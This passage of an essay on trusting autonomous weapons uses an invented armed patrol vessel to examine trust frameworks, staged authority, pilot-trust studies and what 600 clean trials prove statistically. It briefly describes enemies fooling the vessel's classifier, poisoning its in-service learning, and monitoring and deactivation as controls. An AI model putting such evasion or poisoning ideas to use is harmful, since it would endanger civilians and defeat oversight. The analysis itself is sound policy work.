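*Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024), a review of 45 studies, describes trust in autonomous weapons as a binary decision. People who see the weapons as mere tools will be satisfied with reliability and predictability, while those who see them as moral agents will set a higher threshold. Roff and Danks reject this choice because they think the weapons they discuss are neither. Their argument is stronger, since either view can lead a captain to an unsafe assumption. A captain who thinks of the vessel as a tool may suppose that a good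 record is enough, and one who thinks of it as an agent may expect it to show good sense when something unexpected happens.

Roff and Danks suggest that soldiers might come to trust such weapons through a specialised handler, like the handler of a military dog, through training with the whole unit, and through a new way of developing and buying weapons that gives everyone an understanding of them. They suspect that all three may be necessary. *Principles into Practice* links their work to JSP 936, the British armed forces' policy on AI, and adds that transparency is crucial to interpersonal trust because it helps operators understand how a weapon reaches its decisions. This confuses understanding a weapon's mechanism with knowing its values. An operator who can see that the vessel gives great weight to a boat's speed has learned something useful about the mechanism, but has not discovered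 the vessel's values, and it may have none.

### Trusting the makers, or trusting a contract

Devitt thinks research on business management may be a better guide to trustworthy machines than philosophy. She borrows a model in which trust depends on competence (skills, reliability and experience) and integrity (motives, honesty and character), though she does not specify how the two combine. A machine can be competent, but she suggests that integrity may matter only in the engineers, designers and companies behind it, who can report honestly to regulators on how it works. The captain could then trust the vessel and its makers taken together.

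This is a sensible description of what many people mean when they say they trust a machine. But it does not refute the argument against trusting machines, because it accepts that the vessel itself has no integrity. The makers' integrity can also help the captain only to a limited extent, because even an honest engineer may not know how a trained model will classify a kind of boat it has never encountered, and can only admit this.

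Devitt also notes that people judge machines' mistakes more harshly than each other's. A single incompetent act would not destroy trust between people, though a single lapse of integrity can, but one error may be enough to destroy trust in a machine. She cites a Google system that identified wavy vertical lines as a starfish, a mistake that could end someone's trust in it despite good past performance. This harshness is sometimes reasonable, because a mistake that no human would make suggests that the system has been telling images apart by unexpected features, and some of its earlier successes may have been luck.

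*Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022), a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, gives a good example of trust in the people behind a machine. When the French army introduced machines to pack parachutes, its parachute regiments lost confidence in the parachutes. The army helped to restore it by insisting that the machine's supervisor jump with a randomly chosen parachute that the machine had packed. The supervisor, who understood the machine, now had an excellent reason to keep it working, although the machine itself still had no concern for the soldiers. The equivalent for the patrol vessel would be to have the contractor's engineers approach it in a fishing boat while its weapons were live. Few contractors would agree to this, but how firmly they refused could help a captain judge their confidence in the vessel.

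Balis and O'Neill call this "transitive trust", because it passes from a person to a technology. They say the AI that now helps British commanders make decisions benefits from this trust, since its few users either helped develop the system or know those who did. They expect the effect to weaken as AI systems spread and users no longer know the designers.

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, offers another reply. Drawing on Jacovi and colleagues (2021), Devitt holds that to trust an agent is to believe that a set of contracts will be upheld. The contracts state the limits of the trust and place obligations on both the AI and its developer. One contract for the patrol vessel might be that it never fires on a small craft unless it has detected a weapon on board. A captain who trusts the vessel in this sense has a specific belief that trials can support or refute. After an incident,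 investigators can compare what the vessel did with what the contract required. Devitt uses the idea to support "advance control directives", in which commanders decide before deployment what a system may do.

A machine cannot owe anyone anything, so only the developer has an obligation. The contract view therefore amounts to trusting the developer and relying on the vessel. It is useful mainly because the captain must state what the vessel is supposed to do, and where.

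Such a contract is hard to write, as Baier's babysitter example shows. A person can pick up unstated limits, but a contract for a machine has to state them, and hardly anyone would think to mention purple paint. When a reader suggested to Baier that a child sent to post a letter needs no discretion, she replied that the mailboxes in Washington had been sealed on Inauguration Day. If even posting a letter can require judgement, a contract for a patrol is bound to leave something out. Devitt acknowledges that a contract may not fully explain behaviour that emerges unexpectedly, and she leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough to satisfy the law and ethics.

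### The RUSI paper's levels of trust

Balis and O'Neill leave motives out of their definition of trust, under which positive expectations of how an AI system will behave may be enough. They write mainly about AI that helps commanders make decisions, not about armed vessels, and Balis works for QinetiQ, a defence company with a commercial interest in the subject. Still, their framework helps separate the things a captain might doubt. It has five "trust points", which the table applies to the invented vessel.

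| Trust point | What it concerns | A question about the patrol vessel |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | The purpose for which people use the AI | Should the navy send an armed, uncrewed vessel among fishing boats? |
| Data | The information that goes into it | Did the training data include the boats that local people use? |
| Process | How the system, and the people working with it, handle that information | How does the software weigh a boat's speed against its shape? |
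| Output | The result it produces | Is this boat really hostile? |
| Organisational ecosystem | The command structures and checks around it | Would anyone notice a wrong classification in time? |

Deployment trust has three levels. Society has to be willing to allow the use, the armed force has to sanction it, and individuals have to be willing to work with the system. *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024) gives a partly overlapping list of those whose trust armed forces seek: the public, the forces' own personnel, and allies and partners.

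Balis and O'Neill treat the five trust points as multiplicative, so zero trust at one point makes overall trust zero. This is reasonable in part, since excellent data cannot make up for a purpose that the public will not accept. But multiplication also implies that doubling trust at one point would compensate for halving it at another, which is much less plausible. A well-run headquarters does not compensate for training data that include hardly any fishing boats. Balis and O'Neill offer no way to measure the five quantities, so the multiplication is better taken as a warning against depending on any single point.

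Baier's test divides the RUSI paper's five kinds of trust. The people who decide to deploy the vessel, or who run the organisation around it, can betray the captain or let the captain down, whereas a wrong output can only disappoint. Data and process are mixed cases because they involve both software and the people who prepare, supply and supervise it. Much of what the RUSI paper calls trust in AI is therefore ordinary trust in people.

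### What depends on the answer

Whether the captain trusts the vessel or only relies on it makes little difference as long as conditions stay familiar. Either way, the captain wants to know how often the vessel has been right about similar boats in similar waters, and would want much the same information about a lieutenant.

It matters more when something new happens. Suppose a fisherman has a heart attack, and his son turns the boat towards the nearest naval vessel and opens the throttle. Neither the lieutenant's training nor the vessel's trials included anything like this. The captain can still predict what the lieutenant will do. The lieutenant is trying to stop attacks without killing civilians, and so will probably hail the boat and try to see who is on board. The prediction could be wrong, since a frightened officer might shoot. But it rests on knowing what the lieutenant is trying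 to achieve, and that knowledge applies to situations neither of them has seen before.

The captain also knows what the vessel's designers were trying to achieve. This helps the captain predict what the vessel will do only if training has made it act as the designers would have wanted in cases they never considered. Cools and Maathuis report that AI systems are often brittle, meaning they perform poorly on tasks only slightly different from those they were designed for. If every boat in the training data that came straight at the vessel at high speed was attacking, the vessel may well classify this one as an attacker too.

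A good theory of how something works can also support a forecast beyond the existing record, even if the thing has no aims. Anyone who understands magnetism can predict what iron nails will do to a compass, even if nobody has tried it with that compass. With the patrol vessel, the captain has neither shared aims nor a comparable theory to go on, since even specialists find it difficult to follow how deep learning models reach their results. An explanation generated by the system may not help much. Balis and O'Neill describe such an explanation as a story about a decision, which can be compelling without being true.

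So a captain who only relies on a machine needs different evidence in one respect. The captain must know more exactly which situations the machine's record covers than with a lieutenant, who can be expected to notice an unfamiliar situation and to go on caring about the fishermen in it. This may be why people who regulate autonomous weapons prefer to talk about control. McFarland (2022), in *Reconciling Trust and Control in the Regulation of Autonomous Military Systems*, finds that they concentrate on whether humans can keep a system's behaviour sufficiently constrained, and that they hardly discuss relying on trust.

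The machine could do some of the noticing itself. Balis and O'Neill mention systems that monitor themselves and alert a human operator when incoming data start to differ from what they have handled before. Such a system needs only a way to measure unfamiliarity, not commitments of its own, and it could have helped the fishermen while the link was working. After the link failed, the alert would have reached nobody, and the vessel's response to an unfamiliar boat would have depended on what the navy had programmed it to do without the link.

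## What mentoring can do for a machine

Commanders mentor subordinates by working with them, correcting their judgement and gradually widening their authority. For example, a captain who dislikes how a lieutenant handled an unfamiliar boat can go over the incident with the lieutenant, explain what to look for next time, and assign harder patrols if the lieutenant improves. Corn (2016) argues in *Autonomous weapons systems* that a commander cannot do this for a machine, so armed forces should hold autonomous weapons to a higher standard than soldiers before putting them into service.

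### Soldiers as autonomous systems

Corn, a law professor and former US Army officer, points out that soldiers are already autonomous weapon systems. A soldier with a rifle makes independent judgements, and no training covers everything that happens in battle, so nobody can be certain that a soldier will obey the law of war. Yet nobody doubts that states may lawfully send soldiers to fight. Corn explains that the law presumes soldiers will use their judgement within the limits that responsible command imposes.

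The 1977 Geneva Conventions protocol reflects this presumption by defining armed forces as organised forces under a command that is responsible for its subordinates' conduct, with a disciplinary system that enforces the law of war. Basic training only lays a foundation. The unit's commander continues the training and creates a culture in which restraint counts as well as aggression. Commanders have a strong motive to do this properly, because under the doctrine of command responsibility they can be criminally liable for crimes they should have foreseen.

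Corn is thinking of weapons that replicate human reasoning, a much narrower class than the Pentagon's definition covers. In his account, neither Phalanx nor an anti-personnel landmine can tell a lawful target from an unlawful one. Many states have banned the landmine because anybody may step on one, but hardly anyone objects to Phalanx, because its narrow set of targets makes up for its lack of judgement. The patrol vessel meets all kinds of boats, so Corn's argument applies to it even if its software is cruder than that of the weapons he imagined.

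A field commander cannot shape the judgement of such a weapon and can only "unleash" it. Corn compares the weapon to a replacement soldier who goes straight from basic training into combat, without time to train with the unit. The commander then depends almost entirely on what the training school did. The comparison understates the problem, because a new soldier, unlike the weapon, starts absorbing the unit's culture on the first day. The commander has to take the weapon's ability to comply with the law "on faith".

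Armed forces must therefore secure compliance before they field the weapon, and Corn sets three conditions for doing so:

1. The force defines the weapon's task and purpose: the effect it wants, the method, and the limits on use. The task might be to attack enemy ground forces in a populated area, and the purpose to subdue them without endangering friendly troops. Reviewers can then assess the risk of unlawful attacks in that setting, and commanders know where they may not use the weapon.
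2. National authorities set standards of compliance and build them into development and procurement. A weapon that fails them does not enter service.
3. Lawyers review the weapon under Article 36 of the protocol, which obliges states to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Corn observes that few states have a robust review programme. With autonomous weapons, the lawyers must also understand the AI well enough to criticise it.

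Corn wants more confidence in the weapon than a force has in a soldier who has completed training for deployment. He does not ask for zero risk, since nobody asks that of soldiers. He wants this extra confidence for two reasons. First, he argues that people have hidden flaws that show only when it is too late, while experts can examine and debug software with far more certainty than they can examine a person. His example is Staff Sergeant Robert Bales, the American soldier who massacred civilians in Kandahar in 2012. Second, the commander in the field can do almost nothing to correct the weapon, and so needs more assurance at the start.

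Under this higher standard, the patrol vessel and the lieutenant would have to follow the same rule about which boats they may fire on, but the navy would need stronger grounds for expecting the vessel to follow it. Corn sees no reason why a weapon for close combat should weigh proportionality more finely than a soldier does in a firefight. Corn adds that the officials who approve a weapon should answer for its foreseeable failures.

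He also suspects that commanders may not want these weapons. Mission command depends on trust that superiors and subordinates build together, and he calls the commander's lack of influence a possible "Achilles heel".

### How much influence commanders now have

Corn was writing about weapons that no force could yet buy. Operators of some newer systems can set instructions, report mistakes and have the software retrained, so his claim that a commander cannot influence the machine should be reconsidered.

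Instructions restrict a machine's judgement without improving it. The US Air Force is developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. Hurley (2026), in *Preparing USAF Operational Planners For The Ethical Fielding Of Tactical AI Technologies*, suggests that planners might let such an aircraft supply sensor data to help identify a contact, while humans keep the decisions to declare it hostile and to fire. These limits are valuable, but Corn already allowed for them, since he expected commanders to use autonomous weapons within established criteria. Suppose a captain forbids the patrol vessel to fire within five miles of a harbour. A lieutenant given that order would guess that the captain was worried about fishing boats, and would be careful at six miles too. Hurley, an F-15 pilot, warns that machines do not recognise implied tasks or nuances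 of context, so the vessel would probably treat a boat at six miles as it did before the order.

Retraining has a deeper effect. Suppose the captain reports that the vessel keeps marking trawlers as suspicious, and the developers use the reports to retrain it. The captain has then influenced its judgement, which Corn thought commanders could not do. But engineers combine the captain's reports with those from other captains, and the retrained system may not arrive until the patrol season is over. The captain's influence is therefore indirect, much like that of an officer who complains to a training school about its graduates.

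A navy could instead let the captain's own crew retrain the vessel. This would be the closest thing to mentoring a lieutenant, but it would undermine Corn's other safeguard, the approval by lawyers and testers before fielding. The more a captain can change the vessel afterward, the less reliable that approval becomes. Armed forces accept this trade-off with lieutenants, whose commissions assume that commanders will go on developing them, but Corn's scheme has no equivalent for machines.

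### Whether experts can inspect a machine more surely than a person

Corn's confidence in debugging is reasonable for software that follows written rules, but much less so for learned neural networks. In *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith*, Javorsek (2022), a US Air Force colonel then in charge of operational testing for the F-35, compares several ways of building software for air combat. He rates traditional rule-based autopilots as very predictable and explainable, but incapable of novelty. At the other extreme is end-to-end deep reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and reward to turn sensor data directly into actions. He rates it as having high potential for novelty but "very little explainability".

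Unfortunately for the captain, the software most likely to cope with an unfamiliar boat is also the hardest for engineers to explain. Javorsek prefers hybrids, which place learned components within a hierarchy of rules, and expects them to offer some explainability and some novelty.

Part of Corn's premise holds. A navy can copy the vessel's software and run the copies through thousands of simulated encounters, including ones in which everyone dies, which it cannot do with a lieutenant. Such trials show what the software does but not necessarily why, and they have statistical limits. Javorsek also tells testers to expect mismatches between simulation and reality. Corn does not consider that whatever was wrong with Bales was wrong with one man, whereas a hidden flaw in a network is present in every vessel that runs it.

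Corn's first reason for the higher standard is therefore weak for vessels that depend on learned networks, but his second is sound. A captain who can barely correct a weapon has good cause to want more assurance about it, even if nobody can provide it. So the standard may be justified but impossible to meet. Corn accepts that if nobody can validate that a weapon meets the requirements, the force must not field it. To avoid this outcome, a navy could return to his first condition and narrow the task until validation became feasible, perhaps by confining the vessel to a closed military zone where no one fishes.

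### Widening authority by stages

Mentoring a machine means exercising with it, supervising its early missions, correcting its mistakes and gradually extending its authority. The US Army tried part of this at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020. Brewer, Baker and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, describe soldiers in a crewed vehicle working with armed uncrewed ones in live-fire gunnery and training exercises, while researchers measured trust within the teams.

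Javorsek takes his model of staged authority from the car industry. Carmakers released assistance features one after another, kept a human ready to take over, and tracked miles per disengagement, the distance a car covers between human takeovers. He criticised the Air Force for trying to jump from partial automation to full autonomy with one modified jet and very few flight hours. He wanted it to start with features that assist pilots, convert whole squadrons of crewed aircraft for testing, and count hours per disengagement.

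Disengagements, in which a pilot takes over from the software, are an imperfect measure of an autonomous system's performance. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 200 hours of tests, from 2021 to 2023, of an unarmed Canadian two-seat aeroplane that could taxi, take off, cruise and land by itself. Pilots sometimes took over during taxiing because the software accelerated and braked too gently for their taste. These takeovers counted as disengagements, although nothing had gone wrong. The opposite error is more dangerous, because a pilot who trusts a poor system too much will seldom take over, and the system's figures will look excellent.

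The navy could widen the patrol vessel's authority in a similar way. At first the vessel would only report contacts, while the captain classified the same boats independently and compared the answers. Later it could hail boats and warn them off. After that it might fire with the captain's approval, and eventually it might fire unless the captain objected. Its authority need not widen evenly across all tasks. Hurley wants higher-level planners to keep decisions that affect more than the immediate fight, such as changing the time of a strike or accepting more risk, even when operators delegate other tasks to the machine.

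The final stage, in which the vessel acts with no link, removes the person whose corrections made the earlier stages safe. If the captain vetoed four bad engagements in a hundred, the hundred good outcomes depended on the captain as well as the vessel. Before allowing the vessel out of contact, the navy would need to know what the vessel would have done alone. It could find out by running patrols with the weapons locked and logging every decision to fire.

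### Measuring pilots' trust in air combat

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme to build and measure pilots' trust in autonomy. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) explains that the programme began with dogfights because human pilots must master basic close-range manoeuvres before they move on to escort missions or attacks on air defences. Javorsek reports that eight teams entered AI agents in a preliminary contest, and that the winner beat a graduate of the weapons instructor course 5–0.

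This kind of skill does not guarantee that pilots will rely on an agent sensibly. ACE's researchers wanted to know whether a pilot would leave the agent in control when appropriate and take over when not. Johns Hopkins APL, a research laboratory that advised the programme on assessing trust, describes a method in which test pilots flew in the back seat of an L-29 jet trainer while another pilot acted as the AI and carried out combat manoeuvres. Sensors recorded the test pilots' physical responses. This method allows researchers to study trust before an agent is fit to fly a jet, but the stand-in flies like a human, and pilots might react differently to a real agent's stranger flying.

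Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, tested nine pilots in nine live-flight scenarios. Each pilot managed a wider mission while monitoring an autonomous agent in a dogfight. The researchers tracked how pilots disengaged the autonomy, how much they cross-checked it, and their mental workload, and validated these measures against traditional questionnaires. They concluded that these indicators could be measured during flight. They had not yet determined which levels indicated too little, appropriate or too much trust, so we learn more from the experiment about how to measure trust than about whether the pilots trusted the agent appropriately.

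Sorting trust in this way requires comparing it with what the machine can do. *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) gives a rule for this, taken from Okamura and Yamada. Taylor worked at SoarTech, the company that led the first phase of ACE's trust research. The rule uses three probabilities of success at a task: the machine's actual probability (P_auto), the user's estimate of it (P_trust), and the probability if the user does the task by hand (P_man).

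- Over-trust: P_trust > P_man > P_auto
- Under-trust: P_trust < P_man < P_auto

Suppose the captain classifies boats correctly 95% of the time and believes the vessel manages 98%, when it really manages 90%. The captain over-trusts the vessel and will leave it a task that the captain would do better. If the vessel manages 96%, the captain's belief is still too high, but the captain is right to leave the vessel in charge. The rule misses this error because it detects only mistakes that put the wrong party in control. It also treats all failures alike, although sinking a fishing boat is very different from missing an attacker. It helps little when the link is down, because the captain cannot take over.

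SoarTech also built a virtual-reality display to show pilots how a dogfight was going and how likely the agent was to win within the next 30 seconds. Pilots found the indicator of how the fight was going useful, but the agent's chance of winning was hard to compute. Taylor notes that a display meant to calibrate trust must sometimes lower its user's trust in the system.

Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tested an aid that helped pilots divide their attention between the autonomy and other tasks. The pilots flew real combat manoeuvres, but the autonomy was simulated. With the aid, they trusted the autonomy more, performed their tasks better and had a lower mental workload. The aid did not improve the autonomy's flying, so their greater trust came from the help they received in the cockpit.

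*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that by 2023 real AI agents were flying the X-62A, a modified F-16, under the same programme. A safety pilot sat in the cockpit. Officials called the results impressive but withheld details such as the agents' win-loss ratio, citing national security (Breaking Defense, 2024). Outsiders therefore cannot tell from ACE's public record whether the agents' performance justified the pilots' trust.

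### Changing the vessel and changing the captain

When a captain corrects a lieutenant, the same conversation changes the lieutenant's judgement and lets the captain learn from the reply how well the lieutenant has understood. With a machine, these two effects can occur separately, as the table shows for the patrol vessel.

| What happens | Effect on the vessel's judgement | Effect on the captain's understanding |
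|---|---|---|
| They exercise together and nobody alters the software | None | The captain learns which boats the vessel misjudges |
| The captain forbids firing near a harbour | None, though the vessel now uses its judgement in fewer places | Little or none |
| Developers retrain the vessel on the captain's corrections | It changes, possibly in ways nobody intended | Out of date until the captain has seen the new version work |
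| The navy installs a display of how certain the vessel is | None | Better if the display is accurate, worse if it is not |

Most of what people call building trust with a machine is the captain learning how it behaves. This is useful, because a captain who knows that the vessel confuses trawlers with patrol craft can keep it away from trawlers. But confidence can grow faster than knowledge. Wang and colleagues' participants reported that their trust rose gradually while the aircraft cruised steadily, and that they demanded more of it during take-off and landing. The pilots would also tolerate larger and faster test oscillations when they were flying than when the software was, although they knew that it had finer control. The study had only two pilots and three engineers, who rated their own trust afterwards from recordings, and several of the researchers worked for the company that built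 the system. Still, the pattern is familiar, and months of quiet patrols could make the captain comfortable without showing how the vessel handles a boat that charges straight at it.

The captain would learn more from exercises in which the vessel gets things wrong. In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) put 28 people, half of them military pilots, in an F-16 simulator to direct four uncrewed aircraft against air defences. The system gave each suspected target a confidence score, and in some missions the experimenters made the scores misleading. Participants could check a score by opening the data from individual aircraft. A navy could use the same design to train captains, who would learn what the vessel's mistakes look like from the bridge and when its assessments are worth checking.

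### Updates and learning in service

Suppose the captain and the vessel have completed 200 patrols together, and the navy then retrains the vessel to recognise attackers on jet skis. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large set of numbers, and retraining can change many of them at once. The vessel may get better at spotting jet skis but also become more likely to classify small, fast fishing boats as threats. Its hull and name are unchanged, and the captain is as confident in it as before, but the 200 patrols are evidence about the previous version. By contrast, a lieutenant who returns from a two-week course still remembers the patrols, is still bound by the oath, and can tell the captain what the course has changed.

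The vessel's record can remain valid after some updates. A correction to the map display, for example, should not affect how the vessel classifies boats, provided that engineers can show the two are separate. After a deeper change, the navy could run the sensor recordings from the old patrols through the new version and compare its decisions with the earlier ones. Part of the record is still useful if the decisions match, but somebody needs to find out why any of them differ. The navy could also return the vessel to an earlier stage of authority until the new version has a record of its own. Javorsek similarly wants continuous testing, and calls it a myth that forces cannot verify and validate a system continuously.

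Some systems would keep learning from what they encounter, without engineers having to change them. In Homeland Security Newswire, Areej distinguishes these from static systems, which learn from fixed training data and make up most AI today. Learning in service could make the vessel more trustworthy. On a new coast, it might learn that local fishermen steer towards large ships to keep them off their nets, which no trial had included. This would also answer part of Corn's objection, since the vessel, like the replacement soldier, would develop after joining its unit.

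However, approval applies to a system at one point in time, and Areej argues that it may mean less and less as the system adapts. An enemy can also distort what the system learns. If attackers repeatedly disguised themselves as fishermen, the vessel might learn to treat fishermen as attackers. A lieutenant could draw the same false lesson, but would probably mention it to the captain, who could point out that most fishing boats were still harmless.

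Learning across a fleet, which Javorsek lists among the possible uses of autonomy in air combat, would further complicate the captain's position. If the navy's vessels shared what they learned, an incident on a distant coast could change how the captain's vessel behaves. If they learned separately, their behaviour would gradually diverge, and one vessel's record would be of little use in predicting how another would behave.

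Areej recommends clear limits on where and when adaptive systems operate, continuous monitoring, and reliable ways to intervene and to deactivate or reassess them when their behaviour changes. Monitoring and intervention both depend on a working link. A vessel that may lose contact would be safer if it recorded its experience at sea and learned from it in port, where the navy can test the new version before the captain takes it out. The vessel would adapt more slowly, but when the link failed, the captain would still know which version was facing the fishing boat.

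## What testing can show about a machine's judgement

Once the link fails, the captain can no longer correct the vessel and must rely on what the navy already knows about it. Most of that knowledge comes from test and evaluation, the trials by which an armed force finds out whether a system does what its makers claim. The patrol vessel's 600 trials without a wrongful engagement justify less confidence than most people would guess, and how much they justify depends partly on where the captain takes the vessel afterwards.

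### From simulation to sea trials

Testing usually begins on a computer. Engineers feed the software simulated radar tracks and camera images, and record which boats it would fire on. They can run thousands of encounters overnight. Simulation also helps engineers look for odd failures. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, describes a deep learning algorithm that recognised a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire engine in their normal poses in a 3D simulator, but misidentified them in unusual ones. She points out that unusual poses, such as a bus on its side, are rare in everyday driving but typical of a battlefield.

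However, simulated boats do only what a programmer thought of. If nobody considered that a fisherman's son might race towards a warship for medical help, the simulation won't include that case, no matter how many times it is run.

Next, engineers connect the vessel's real computer and sensors to the simulator. They may discover that the processor falls behind when thirty boats appear at once, or that engine vibration blurs the camera. They still learn little about glare, spray or salt on the lens, so the navy then holds trials at sea. In the early trials, called developmental, the makers' engineers usually run the vessel on a closed range against hired boats that follow a script. In the later ones, called operational, ordinary sailors run it and the boats have more freedom. Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of both kinds, and lawyers review the weapon separately.

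Even operational trials don't reproduce every condition of service. Hired crews know that nobody will shoot them, so they don't panic as fishermen might. The trials may cover only one coast in one season. The range staff will want to be able to stop an armed vessel at any moment, so the navy could easily complete all 600 trials without testing the vessel when nobody can stop it. Service is the most realistic test, but there the navy learns about a wrongful engagement only after the vessel has fired on someone.

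### What 600 clean trials establish

Let p be the probability that the vessel wrongfully fires on a civilian craft in a single encounter. If the trials are independent, the probability of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The navy wants to know how large p could be without making its clean record a surprise. By convention, statisticians look for the value of p at which such a record would occur only 5% of the time:

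(1 − p)^600 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/600 = 0.5%

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the shortcut, known as the "rule of three", gives a 95% upper bound. A vessel that wrongfully fires on one civilian craft in every 200 would complete 600 trials without a wrongful firing only about one time in twenty, so the navy can reasonably rule out anything worse. But the navy cannot tell a mediocre vessel from an excellent one this way, because a vessel that errs once in 1,000 encounters would complete the trials without an error more than half the time.

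Whether 0.5% is acceptable depends on the traffic. If the vessel meets 40 civilian boats a day, an error rate of 0.5% means that it fires on one of them every five days on average. At 1 in 10,000, it does so about every eight months. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the navy needs about 30,000 trials without a failure (3/n = 1/10,000). At ten trials a day, this takes more than eight years, by which time the navy would probably have replaced the software. If the vessel wrongfully fires once during the trials, the navy needs about 47,000 in total.

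These figures hold only if each trial adds new information. If the navy devised 20 encounters and ran each 30 times, and the software responded identically to every repeat, the navy would in effect have run 20 trials, and the upper bound would be about 14%. The mix of boats matters too. If only six of the 600 charged straight at the vessel, the navy has six trials of that behaviour, and a vessel that fires on 39% of such boats would have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing all six. If none charged, the record contains no direct evidence about how the vessel responds to a charging boat.

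All 600 craft were civilian, so a vessel with a broken gun would also have passed. To find out whether the vessel detects attackers, the navy also needs trials in which some boats play the enemy.

The navy needs far fewer trials for a simple written rule, such as one that prevents the gun from firing inside a harbour, because engineers can also check it by reading the code.

### Why one record supports different degrees of trust

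Suppose further trials show that the vessel detects 98% of hostile craft. Suppose also that it misjudges 0.5% of civilian craft as hostile, roughly the highest rate that is plausible given its clean record. If it then judges an approaching boat hostile, the probability that it is right depends on both these rates and on the base rate, the share of boats in the area that are hostile. These rates alone therefore don't show that the verdict is 98% or 99.5% likely to be right.

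Bayes' rule combines the base rate with the vessel's accuracy. If h is the base rate, then:

P(boat is hostile, given a "hostile" verdict) = 0.98h / (0.98h + 0.005(1 − h))

The numerator is the share of all contacts that are hostile and that the vessel judges hostile. The denominator adds the civilian craft that it misjudges. On a fishing coast where 1 contact in 200 is hostile, h is 0.005:

0.0049 / (0.0049 + 0.004975) ≈ 0.496

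In a strait where the navy expects a raid and 1 contact in 2 is hostile, h is 0.5:

0.49 / (0.49 + 0.0025) ≈ 0.995

So the verdict is right about half the time on the fishing coast and about 99.5% of the time in the strait. The table shows the same calculation in numbers of boats, for 40,000 contacts.

| Share of contacts that are hostile | Hostile craft that the vessel judges hostile | Civilian craft that the vessel judges hostile | "Hostile" verdicts that are right |
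|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 19,600 | 100 | 99.5% |
| 1 in 20 | 1,960 | 190 | 91.2% |
| 1 in 200 | 196 | 199 | 49.6% |
| 1 in 2,000 | about 20 | about 200 | 8.9% |

The vessel is equally accurate in every row. There are so many more fishing boats than attackers on the coast that the tiny fraction it mistakes for attackers is as many boats as the real attackers it identifies, even though it identifies nearly all of them.

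The vessel's judgement that a boat is harmless, unlike its alarms, is less reliable in the strait than on the fishing coast. About one boat in 50 that it judges harmless in the strait is hostile, compared with one in 10,000 on the coast. A captain should therefore trust its alarms more in the strait and its judgements that a boat is harmless more on the coast.

The 600 trials are also compatible with a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, and at that rate 98% of alarms on the fishing coast would be right. The captain therefore cannot tell from the trial record alone whether half of the vessel's alarms there will be wrong or hardly any.

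One "hostile" verdict multiplies the odds that a boat is hostile by 0.98/0.005, or 196. A second "hostile" verdict of the same accuracy, from a source that makes unrelated mistakes, would multiply them by 196 again. On the fishing coast, that would raise the probability that the boat is hostile from about half to 99.5%. The captain can supply a second opinion while the link is working. A second look by the same software helps much less, because whatever misled it the first time is probably still in view.

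### When the calculation breaks down

These figures apply to a patrol only if the boats it meets resemble those in the trials. The false alarm rate varies with conditions. It might be 0.1% in calm daylight and 5% in fog among boats of an unfamiliar build, in which case an overall figure of 0.5% reflects the mix of conditions the navy happened to choose for the trials. Cools and Maathuis conclude that even a strong reliability framework cannot fully guarantee how an autonomous weapon will perform, because its subsystems interact unpredictably and military operations produce unexpected situations.

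The base rate can also change during a patrol. If the link failed because an enemy jammed it, an attack is more likely than it was an hour earlier, whereas a broken antenna does not make the boats any more dangerous. The vessel may have no way to detect which has happened.

Unlike fog, an enemy will try to fool the vessel and will look for whatever the trials missed. Attackers who learn that the vessel ignores boats with their nets out will put nets out. The 98% detection rate will then no longer hold, and if the navy makes the vessel more likely to classify boats with nets as attackers, the vessel will fire on more fishermen. An enemy might even want the vessel to sink fishermen, and could use false radio signals to make a trawler look like an attacker. Cummings notes that researchers had already demonstrated attacks on systems that read street signs and recognise faces. The navy can pay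 a team to try to deceive the vessel before it enters service. If the team fails, the navy learns that those people could not find a trick in the time they had, which is useful but doesn't show the limit of what an enemy might find.

Vessels that run the same software share its faults, so if one misjudges a civilian boat, the others probably will too, and sending a second vessel to check on the first adds little. Lieutenants tend to misjudge different boats, because one is tired, say, and another has never seen a dhow, so one may catch another's mistake. This difference remains even if 20 lieutenants and 20 vessels meet the same traffic and wrongfully fire on the same number of civilian boats on average. An enemy who finds a disguise that works on one vessel can use it against the whole fleet on the same night.

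Shared software also has advantages. Trials of one copy are evidence about all of them, whereas a navy has to judge each lieutenant separately. Engineers can also correct a fault in every copy. People's errors, moreover, are less independent than the comparison suggests. Cummings describes how American F-15 pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq in 1994 mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. Someone on an American radar aircraft had given the helicopters permission to enter the zone, but the controller on the same aircraft who was talking to the fighters did not know. One government investigation found 130 human errors that contributed to the accident. Several people could have caught the mistake, but a breakdown in communication prevented more than one of them from doing so.

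### Certifying machines and licensing people

States license drivers and pilots because they have to decide which strangers to trust with dangerous machines. Cummings proposes something similar for autonomous weapons, though she calls it certification and does not compare it to licensing.

Cummings begins by arguing that human control at the moment of attack is often not meaningful. Even an attentive person takes about half a second to see a problem and act, and people under time pressure overlook relevant information. Many who want to ban offensive autonomous weapons argue that every use of them should stay under "meaningful human control". Cummings thinks humans have the most meaningful control earlier, when they decide which targets to attack and under what conditions.

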